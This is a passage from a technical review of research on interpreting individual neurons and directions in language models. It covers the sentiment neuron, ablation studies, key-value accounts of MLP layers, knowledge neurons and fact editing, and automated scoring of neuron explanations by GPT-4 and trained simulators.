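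The L1 penalty helps explain why the first analysis gave such a different impression. Suppose unit A has the value s, the sentiment of the review, and unit B has the value 0.9s. Both carry the same information. A classifier that needs a total of 2s can give A a weight of 2, for an L1 penalty of 2, or give B a weight of 2.22, for a penalty of 2.22. Any mixture has a penalty above 2, so the classifier gives A all the weight and B none. The more common L2 penalty, which is based on squared weights, would lead to a weight of about 1.1 for A and 1.0 for B. A weight of zero in an L1-penalized classifier therefore means that the unit adds too little to the units already chosen, but it may still be a good predictor by itself.

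The sentiment neuron was nonetheless not a fluke of one training run. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the language model, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, with the opposite sign, as in an earlier reproduction by Nvidia.

They also tested how easily added words could mislead the classifier. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank test sentence reduced accuracy with all units from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, and adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16 percent. One extra word made little difference to accuracy on the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra words brought it close to 50 percent. When the classifier instead received each unit's average over the whole text, its accuracy on the Treebank stayed at about 89 percent with either word.

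This weakness comes from reading only the final state, and it is not specific to the sentiment neuron, since the classifier in the test used every unit. A language model uses its state at the end of a text to predict what comes next, and the latest words matter more for that prediction than the opening ones. Radford and colleagues had described the unit as an estimate of local sentiment. Anyone who uses its final value to judge the whole review is relying on it for something training never required.

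### Sufficiency, necessity and causal influence

A unit is sufficient for reading a property if a classifier given only that unit does about as well as one given all units. It is necessary for reading the property if a classifier trained on all the other units does much worse. It has causal influence if changing its value while the model runs changes what the model predicts or writes.

The threshold result on IMDB is strong evidence of sufficiency. If guessing scores 50 percent, the single unit achieves 42.30 of the 42.88 points that all units gain over guessing, or 99 percent. On the Treebank, the share is 92 percent, based on Donnelly and Roegiest's figures. The neuron is close to sufficient on long reviews and somewhat less so on short ones. The random draws show that many other groups of units also suffice.

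The classifiers trained without the neuron show that it is not necessary for reading sentiment from the model, because the remaining 4,095 units support nearly the same accuracy. This refutes the claim that almost all of the model's information about sentiment sits in one unit, if that means that little of it sits anywhere else. Radford and colleagues had inferred the claim from the small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 percent. That gap is evidence that the neuron is sufficient, but it would be the same if a hundred other units held copies of the same information.

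The generated reviews are evidence of the neuron's causal influence, and the re-analysis doesn't undermine that evidence. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron from a list of recorded values after the language model had processed the text. During processing, the neuron was still active and its output fed into the gates of all the other units at every step, so some of the sentiment information in those units may have come from it. Testing this would require holding the neuron at zero during the run, as Lakretz and colleagues did with the number units, then checking whether a classifier can still read sentiment from the other units and whether the model's predictions get worse. Neither paper reports this experiment.

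Even this experiment would measure something different from the steering test. Suppose a later part of the network computes the smaller of 1 and u + v, where u and v are two units that both have the value 1 on positive reviews. The result is 1, and ablating u doesn't change it, because v is enough. Setting u to −1 lowers the result to 0, and so does ablating both units. A researcher who steers u would conclude that it controls the output, while one who ablates only u would conclude that it does nothing.

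### Whether selective units matter in image networks

Donnelly and Roegiest saw their result as agreeing with Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. That study did switch units off in running networks, though these were image classifiers and not language models. Morcos and colleagues asked whether the units that respond most specifically to one class of images are also the ones the network needs most. For each unit they computed a class selectivity index,

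selectivity = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

where m_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and m_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit active only on dogs scores 1, and one equally active on every class scores 0.

They then fixed each unit at zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase error less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative relation, and later layers showed none. There was also no sign that selective units mattered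 more in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

Other experiments in the study supported the same conclusion. Removing units reduced accuracy faster in networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they can only memorize, than in networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective single units may be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, and that the result might not apply to units selective for features, which would include a unit that detects an open quotation mark.

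Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that averaging over all images can hide a unit's role. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each caused a loss of more than 10 points in at least one class when ablated. A unit's selectivity predicted its largest loss in any class well, but not the overall loss. Similarly, the effect of Lakretz and colleagues' singular unit disappeared when averaged over natural sentences.

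Redundancy is a second reason why removing one unit may reveal little. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked units in small image classifiers by selectivity and ablated growing groups of them. When they ranked the units of all layers together, selectivity was again a poor guide to importance. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the selective units did more damage, at least in networks with ReLU. Units in deeper layers tend to be more selective, so a ranking across layers partly reflects differences between layers rather than between units. Morcos and colleagues had also looked at layers separately and had not found that selective units mattered more, but for that comparison they removed units one at a time, which means a redundant unit in the same layer can make up for the loss.

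Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, accepted the point about redundancy and therefore changed the training, adding a term to the loss that rewards or penalizes selectivity in all units at once. In one network, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing about two points. In another, a moderate reduction raised accuracy by more than two points. Increasing selectivity above its natural level always lowered accuracy.

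These experiments show that an image network can do without selective units if training discourages them, but a network that has developed such units may still depend on them. Leavitt and Morcos also list the re-analysis of the sentiment neuron among ablation studies and describe its effects on performance as equivocal. The re-analysis measured the performance of a new classifier trained after the deletion, while the language model itself ran unchanged.

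### Removing sentiment from running transformers

Later researchers ran the missing kind of experiment on transformers, mostly with directions in the residual stream rather than single neurons. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction along which positive and negative texts differ. It involves many coordinates, as expected in a space without a privileged basis. They chose Treebank sentences that the model Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent, and removed the direction from the stream at every token and layer. Accuracy fell to 62 percent, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. The model evidently gathers the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that ends it, much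 as the sentiment neuron shifted most at the end of a sentence.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) comes closer to single neurons. It ranked the MLP neurons in each layer by their contribution to an emotion, then set the top ones to zero at the last token. Zeroing two to four per layer sharply reduced the emotion's strength, and zeroing up to 128 added little. But two per layer is already 60 neurons in a 30-layer model. The experiment also measured the emotion's strength along a direction inside the model, not in the text the model wrote.

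Comparison with random directions also has a weakness, because removing a direction the model uses heavily changes the activations more than removing a random one. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, a study of two small Qwen models. They derived eight directions from texts labeled with emotions such as joy and anger. Using only the activations' values along these directions, a probe could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 88.66 percent accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70 percent in the larger. Removing the directions from the running models lowered the models' own accuracy from about 87 to 78 percent, so the models relied partly on these directions and partly on other information. Removing eight random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point, but it also changed the activations far less.

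Khan and colleagues therefore removed the emotion directions only partially, to match the size of the disturbance from removing random directions. The extra loss from removing emotion directions rather than random ones shrank to 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On movie-review sentences from the Stanford data, the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither figure remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

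## What transformer neurons read and what they write

Unlike an LSTM's memory cell, an MLP neuron in a transformer carries nothing from one word to the next. Researchers therefore began to ask which inputs activate a neuron and how its output vector changes the prediction. They also had far more units to search. GPT-2 Medium, a transformer OpenAI released in 2019, has 98,304 neurons, compared with the 1,300 units in the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied.

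### Keys and values

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, but early research on transformers mostly examined attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP layer works like a memory in which each neuron's input weights are a key and its output vector is the value stored under that key. The layer's output is then a sum of values, each weighted by how well its key matches the stream. This account doesn't change the layer's arithmetic, but it adds the hypothesis that each key matches a pattern in the text so far and its value raises the scores of tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Earlier "neural memory" networks used nearly the same sum, but their weights had to add up to 1, so a larger weight on one memory left less for the others. An MLP layer doesn't have this constraint,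 and any number of its neurons can be active at once. Researchers still use the key-value account, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

To test the first half of the hypothesis, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most, and a graduate student wrote down every pattern shared by at least three of these beginnings. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the beginnings. In the lower layers, most patterns were shallow. For example, one neuron's top beginnings all ended in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upward, the beginnings more often shared a topic, such as television shows, without sharing any wording.

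Three examples out of 25 is a low bar for counting something as a pattern. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which suggests that many of these neurons don't represent a single thing. Only one student labeled each neuron, so it is unknown whether a second would have found the same patterns.

### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

The second half of the hypothesis concerns what a neuron writes. The model's last matrix turns the stream into token scores, so multiplying a neuron's output vector by that matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes. Take an invented model whose stream has three coordinates and whose vocabulary has three tokens, and a neuron with the output vector (2, −1, 0):

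| Token | Row of the last matrix | Effect at activation 1 | Effect at activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | (1, 0, 0) | +2 | +6 |
| July | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| the | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | −3 |

The neuron promotes "1984" and suppresses "the", and we can work this out from the weights without running the model on any text. The calculation assumes that the output vector reaches the last matrix unchanged, so it ignores the rescaling step before that matrix and any later layers that respond to the vector.

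Geva and colleagues checked how often the token a neuron promoted most was the one that followed its top-activating example. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers, the rate rose to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random token, so the projection does carry information there. The test is strict because it compares a single token with a single example. Among the 100 neurons with the most sharply peaked projections, 46 had at least one match in their top 50 examples. Geva and colleagues suggest that the projection fails in lower layers because those layers don't yet use the same coordinates as the output.

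Even in the upper layers, one neuron rarely determines the prediction. A typical input activated 10 to 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the token the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any neuron.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, also examined the negative end of the projection, the tokens a neuron suppresses, in Meta's OPT models. They found neurons that are active on one to five tokens, usually variants of one word, whatever the context. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 of them. One that is active on "school" and its variants promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses the variants of "school" most. Over 80 percent of these neurons have output vectors that point away from the tokens that activate them. This makes sense because the stream starts out representing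 the current token and has to end up representing a prediction of the next one.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many neurons in GPT-2 medium whose projections single out a coherent set of tokens. One raises the scores of the whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Neurons that promote a set become more common from the middle of the network onward, but neurons that suppress one outnumber them in the last layers. The suppressing neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the suppressed set. Someone who looked only at when a neuron that suppresses years is active would therefore conclude that it predicts years, although it makes them less likely. Gurnee and colleagues think the two kinds of neuron together produce a better-calibrated estimate of whether a year comes next.

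### Neurons that adjust confidence, attention or position

Gurnee and colleagues also noticed a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on any token's score. Training penalizes large weights, so these weights were probably useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how such "entropy neurons" act.

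Suppose a second neuron in the invented model adds (0, 0, 12) to the stream, and the rescaling step brings every vector to a length of 5. Every row of the last matrix has a zero in the third place, so the projection shows no effect from this neuron. Without the neuron, the stream is (4, −3, 0), which already has length 5, and "1984" gets a probability of 97 percent. With the neuron, the stream is (4, −3, 12), which has length 13. Rescaling shrinks the first two coordinates to 1.54 and −1.15, and the probability of "1984" falls to 75 percent, though the three tokens stay in the same order of probability.

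Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, first normally and then with the rescaling factor held constant. Holding the factor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found that about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions barely affect the last matrix's output, and that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these. Llama 2 7B and several other models also have entropy neurons.

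One of the six is especially active when a passage repeats and the model becomes very sure of its predictions. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence of the passage, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70 percent. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

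Other neurons affect attention. Gurnee and colleagues describe one in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium that makes an attention head in the next layer attend to the start-of-text token. That token contributes very little to the head's output, so the output shrinks. When the researchers removed the neuron's contribution to the head's input, attention to the start token fell and the head's output grew.

Voita and colleagues found neurons whose activity depends on a token's position, regardless of what the text says. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons switch on and off at staggered intervals and together cover all positions. Positional neurons appeared even in a model trained without explicit information about position, though none of those switched on and off repeatedly. The output vectors of positional neurons don't seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens, so Voita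 and colleagues concluded that the key-value account is true of some neurons but not of MLP layers in general.

In some early layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70 percent of the neurons were "dead", meaning they stayed at zero throughout a collection of over 20 million tokens. These neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in that collection. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies its rescaling steps at a different point, had no dead neurons, so the number of dead neurons depends on design details.

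### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron reflects something about language and not an accident of training, a second model trained from different starting weights might develop it too. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to rank units in LSTMs. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's best correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. They then subtracted the best correlation obtained after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average difference across those models exceeded 0.5.

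Only 1.23 percent of neurons in GPT-2 medium, 1.26 percent in a small Pythia model, and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small counted as universal. Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. Some are active on a single word, some when the previous token contains a comma, and some in medical text. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a neuron that is most active on that letter and less active on tokens that begin with it.

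Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentages as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a model does. They acknowledge that the cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary. The test also requires one neuron to match one neuron, so if one model uses a single neuron for medical text and another spreads the same function across three, the test may count none of them. But the team also found that universal neurons are mostly off and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that responds to one thing. The other neurons' inputs to the nonlinearity usually follow a bell curve, which doesn't suggest a single meaning.

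*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80 percent were still universal at the next stages. Ablating them significantly increased the models' loss, and the effect on predictions was especially large for neurons in the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so the fairest comparison is with ablating other neurons with equally large weights.

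### Ranking neurons with a probe

Researchers can also start from a property, such as being a verb, and look for the neurons that carry it. Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the property from all units at once, then ranked the units by the size of their weights. They combined L1 and L2 penalties to keep the probe from leaving out redundant units, as the L1-penalized sentiment classifier had.

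In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues extended the method to transformers, including BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. Their "neurons" were the 9,984 coordinates of the vectors passed between layers. A probe given only the 400 highest-ranked coordinates identified parts of speech with 95.86 percent accuracy, compared with 96.04 percent when given all of them. Labels for a word's role in the structure of the sentence required about 1,500 coordinates.

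A control task, in which every word had a random label, tested whether the probe was merely memorizing words. Accuracy on the real task was 14 points higher than on the control task when the probe used all coordinates, and 32 points higher when it used only the top 400. The smaller set therefore leaves less room for memorization.

Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that this check can't show whether BERT itself uses the 400 coordinates. Zeroing coordinates was a poor test of use, because zeroing about 400 of the 768 in an early layer usually left the output unchanged. So they shifted the top-ranked coordinates toward their average for the opposite value, such as from singular to plural, and counted how often the model produced the same word in the other form.

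For Spanish number in the last layer, shifting the top 80 coordinates from their own ranking by differences in average values did this in 40 percent of cases. With the ranking from a linear probe like that of Dalvi and colleagues, it took 150 coordinates to reach 23 percent. For English tense in the same layer, however, the linear probe's ranking did slightly better, at 51 percent against 46, though it needed twice as many coordinates.

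### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a bolder claim, that a handful of MLP neurons express a particular fact. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored each neuron by its contribution to the probability of "Dublin". If P(v) is this probability with neuron i set to the value v, and a_i is the neuron's normal activation, the score is

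score_i = a_i · ∫ P′(α·a_i) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The integral adds up the effects of small changes as the neuron goes from zero to its normal activation. Only this neuron changes, so the result equals P(a_i) − P(0), the probability lost by ablating it. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.25 without the neuron, the score is 0.15. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

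A neuron might score highly because of a prompt's wording rather than the fact it expresses. "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" therefore phrased each fact in several ways and kept only neurons that scored highly for most of the phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. But the paper adjusted the threshold until the average fell between two and five, so the small number is partly a product of the method.

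Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. To change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output weights and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons.

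Random neurons are a weak control here because many are barely active on the prompt, so changing their output weights has little effect on the residual stream. The edit also inserts the new answer, so its success shows that the neurons are active at the right moment and can affect the output, but not that they stored the old fact.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", it traced BERT's choice of "this" or "that" largely to one neuron and its choice of "these" or "those" to another. Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that were not used to find it, such as "several" and "both". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often occurs with plural nouns but is grammatical with singular ones. The neuron thus tracks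 which words tend to occur together, which only roughly matches the grammatical rule.

Zeroing the neurons changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices. In tests on facts that Niu and colleagues cite, the edit produced the intended answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

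The 5.2 percent is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the determiner stands right next to its noun, and ablating the LSTM's number units also did little damage on simple sentences. Their tests of ROME, a later method that edits an MLP layer's weights, are stronger evidence. After they used it to change Canada's capital to Rome in a version of GPT-2, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still called Ottawa the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". The edit changed what follows a certain string of words, while a person who learned the new fact would change both answers.

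*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extended the search for knowledge neurons to a model that handles images as well as text. The study measured how much target knowledge the model lost when the chosen neurons were suppressed, and how much other knowledge it kept. Suppressing neurons chosen by an earlier method did the least harm to other knowledge but also removed less of the target. Suppressing neurons that do very little would also leave other knowledge mostly intact, so a claim that a few neurons carry a fact needs both measurements.

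## How language models write and score explanations of neurons

Graduate students labeled 160 neurons for Geva and colleagues, but GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to label neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron from passages on which the neuron was active. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on other passages. The explanation score measures how closely the predicted activations match the real ones. Most later systems use this procedure with some changes.

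### From passages to a score

Bills and colleagues first ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and recorded the activations. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a summary for a university class, the team showed GPT-4 examples from the 20 passages on which a neuron was most active, because random passages led to worse explanations.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a prompt containing five excerpts of 64 tokens each, with an activation next to every token. Bills and colleagues set negative activations to zero, scaled the rest from 0 to 10, and rounded them to whole numbers. For neurons active on fewer than 20 percent of tokens, they used a modified prompt that listed only the tokens with nonzero activations, to avoid long runs of zeros. GPT-4 replied with a phrase such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment"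 (The Decoder, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*).

The next step uses GPT-4 as a simulator. It receives the explanation and a new passage, and gives each token a number from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s over all tokens in the test passages:

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. Suppose a neuron is active on the word "film" and, more weakly, on the names of actors, but GPT-4's explanation mentions only the word "film". On a five-token sentence, the calculation might look like this:

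| Token | Real a | Simulated s | a − ā | s − s̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | −2 | 4.8 |
| new | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | −2 | 4.8 |
| film | 8 | 10 | 5.6 | 8 | 44.8 |
| stars | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | −2 | 4.8 |
| Brando | 4 | 0 | 1.6 | −2 | −3.2 |

The products add up to 56. The squared deviations add up to 51.2 for the real activations and 80 for the simulated ones, and the square root of 51.2 × 80 is 64. The score is 56/64, or 0.875.

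The score of 0.875 is high for an explanation that misses one of the two things the neuron responds to, because the largest activation dominates the sum. An explanation that mentioned only actors, with a simulated 10 on "Brando" and 0 elsewhere, would score 0.25. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score. If the simulator had given "film" a 5 instead of a 10, the score would still be 0.875.

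The score also depends on the choice of test passages. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, five random passages of 64 tokens contain an active token only about 3 percent of the time. When every real activation is zero, the correlation is undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore reported one score for random passages alone and another, called "top-and-random", for five top-activating and five random passages.

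### Scoring by intervention

A correlation with recorded activations tests only whether the explanation describes when the neuron is active. Bills and colleagues also defined a score that tests whether the description is good enough to stand in for the neuron while the model runs:

ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

In this formula, m(x) is the model's normal next-token probabilities on the text x. The term m(x, n = s(x)) is the probabilities when the simulated activations s(x) replace neuron n's real ones, and m(x, n = μ) is the probabilities when the neuron's average activation μ replaces the real ones. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the tokens. E averages over texts.

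The denominator measures the damage from replacing the neuron's activations with their average, and the numerator measures the damage from replacing them with the simulated activations. If the denominator is 0.008 and the numerator is 0.002, the score is 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that does no better than the constant average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Atkinson and Feucht call this score the gold standard, but it takes a lot of computation. Every new explanation requires more runs of the subject model (the model under study) with altered activations, whereas the correlation reuses recorded activations. Bills and colleagues found the correlation a reasonable proxy and used it for most of their results.

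GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and used them to predict activations, so a high score could in principle come from wording that helps GPT-4 but means little to a person. To check this, the researchers asked people to judge explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

### What GPT-4 managed to explain

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply for larger subject models. OpenAI suggested that larger models may have lower scores because their later layers are harder to explain.

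A low score can mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation, that the simulator misapplied a good one, or that no short explanation exists. The evidence suggests that all three happen. More capable explainers produced higher scores, though the gains were slow, and human explanations were still better than GPT-4's. Larger simulators also did better but did not reach human performance. Even a better explainer would fail on neurons that respond to many unrelated things if its explanations had to be short.

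GPT-4 also tended to write explanations that were too broad. Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Leo Gao with noticing this and with finding a "don't stop" neuron. The research group EleutherAI illustrates the problem with a similar example, a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every active case, but it also predicts activity on "bus stop". "Stop after don't" avoids that mistake but misses the cases after "won't". EleutherAI points out that simulation scoring favors the broad explanation. This happens because the top-activating test passages all contain the right kind of "stop", and the random ones rarely contain the word.

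One remedy, which raised the scores, was to have GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples and then revise the explanation using the neuron's measured activations on them. The team also compared explanations with a lookup table of the neuron's average activation for each token. Neurons that the table predicts badly probably depend on context, and the comparison led the team to several such neurons, including some that respond to similes.

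Even a perfect explanation of this kind would describe only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, but the explanation would be the same in either case.

### Directions that score better than neurons

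When neurons each respond to several things, a weighted sum of their activations may respond to only one. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 4 on films and dates, B on dates and recipes, and C on films and recipes, and each is 0 on the remaining topic. The sum A − B + C is then 8 on films and 0 on both dates and recipes. This combination has a simple explanation, although none of the three neurons does. Its weights define a direction in the space of the layer's activations.

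Bills and colleagues searched for directions like this in layer 10. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and had GPT-4 simulate its activations from the explanation. They then held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction's weights to increase the correlation between its real and simulated activations. They could use gradients for this because the correlation changes smoothly with the weights. GPT-4 then explained the adjusted direction, and they repeated the cycle.

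The directions they found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5 percent of the neurons.

The comparison favors the directions because the search tuned them, but not the neurons, for a high score. A high score also doesn't mean that the model uses the direction. But the search did show that the layer's activity contains many patterns that a short phrase can describe and that single neurons mostly fail to isolate. That made neurons look like the wrong thing to explain. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers began training on language models later in 2023, are also used to find directions that are easier to interpret than neurons, but training them doesn't require explanations from a language model.

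### A trained explainer and a trained simulator

Other researchers kept explaining neurons and improved the explanations. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with gated neurons. Because these neurons can have negative activations, they gave each one two descriptions, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative. One neuron, for example, was strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest.

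Choi and colleagues collected passages from a million chat conversations and from web pages, and gave the explainer 10 to 20 of the top-activating ones. They marked the most active tokens with braces and left the rest of the text readable, whereas Bills and colleagues had listed an activation for every token. The new format led to higher scores.

Their most effective change was to have the explainer write many candidate descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. Among five candidates for the positive activations of neuron 8883 in layer 31, one mentioned stability and reliability and scored 0.08, while the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86. The neuron responds to spelling, but the weaker candidate described a meaning.

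As the number of candidates grew, the average score of the best one rose along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. A curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the average for up to 50. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores. Choi and colleagues suspect that this made the candidates less varied, and the method depends on variety.

Scoring so many candidates with the original kind of simulator would have taken too much computation, because it needed a large model and a long prompt. For each token, that simulator averaged the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. With probabilities of 0.5 for 10, 0.3 for 8 and 0.2 for 0, the simulated activation would be 7.4. Choi and colleagues instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the activations directly, using pairs of descriptions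 and real activations. The first round of training used randomly chosen descriptions, and the second used the ones that the simulator from the first round scored highest.

They also fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and they trained it on the highest-scoring ones. With 50 candidates, the tuned model scored as well as the original would have with about 150. For the full set, the tuned explainer wrote 25 candidates per description. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

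To compare the descriptions with human ones, Choi and colleagues had the best of four annotators, a team member, describe 100 neurons. The annotator saw the same passages as the explainer and could revise each description after seeing its score. Each neuron took about 3.6 minutes. At that pace, writing two descriptions of every neuron would take about 27 years of full-time work.

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons on which the automated description won |
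|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 70B, prompted only | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The trained simulator used for the first row might have favored the style of the automated descriptions, because it had learned from similar ones. In the second row, which removes that possible advantage, the automated descriptions still scored slightly higher. However, they were the best of 25 attempts, while the annotator made about three per neuron.

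The table also shows that changing only the simulator lowered the score of the same descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38. So the gap between 0.61 and the average of 0.151 that Bills and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL doesn't measure how much explanations had improved. The subject model was also different, and Choi and colleagues tested with 20 top-activating passages and five random ones, a much smaller share of random passages than Bills and colleagues used. In Llama, scores fell only up to layer 11 and then rose, so later layers aren't always harder to explain.

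Choi and colleagues warn that their descriptions cover only a neuron's strongest activations. When they traced particular outputs back to neurons, the important neurons were sometimes much less active than in their top passages, and the descriptions may not apply at those lower levels. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### How much of a score comes from the explanation

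Even a trained simulator has to produce a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) replaced this with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the explanation. Zhang and Wang report that scoring five examples took about 4 seconds this way and 74 seconds with simulation. They estimate that explaining and scoring 1.5 million dictionary features costs about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods using commercial models. The faster scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the two methods often differ on which features have good explanations.

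All these scores depend on how researchers choose the test passages. For example, the sentence about Brando has activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 4. If researchers add a random sentence of five tokens on which the neuron is inactive, a prediction of 1 for every token in the first sentence and 0 for every token in the second has a correlation of 0.47 with the real activations. Anyone who knows which sentence came from the top-activating set can make this prediction without an explanation of the neuron.

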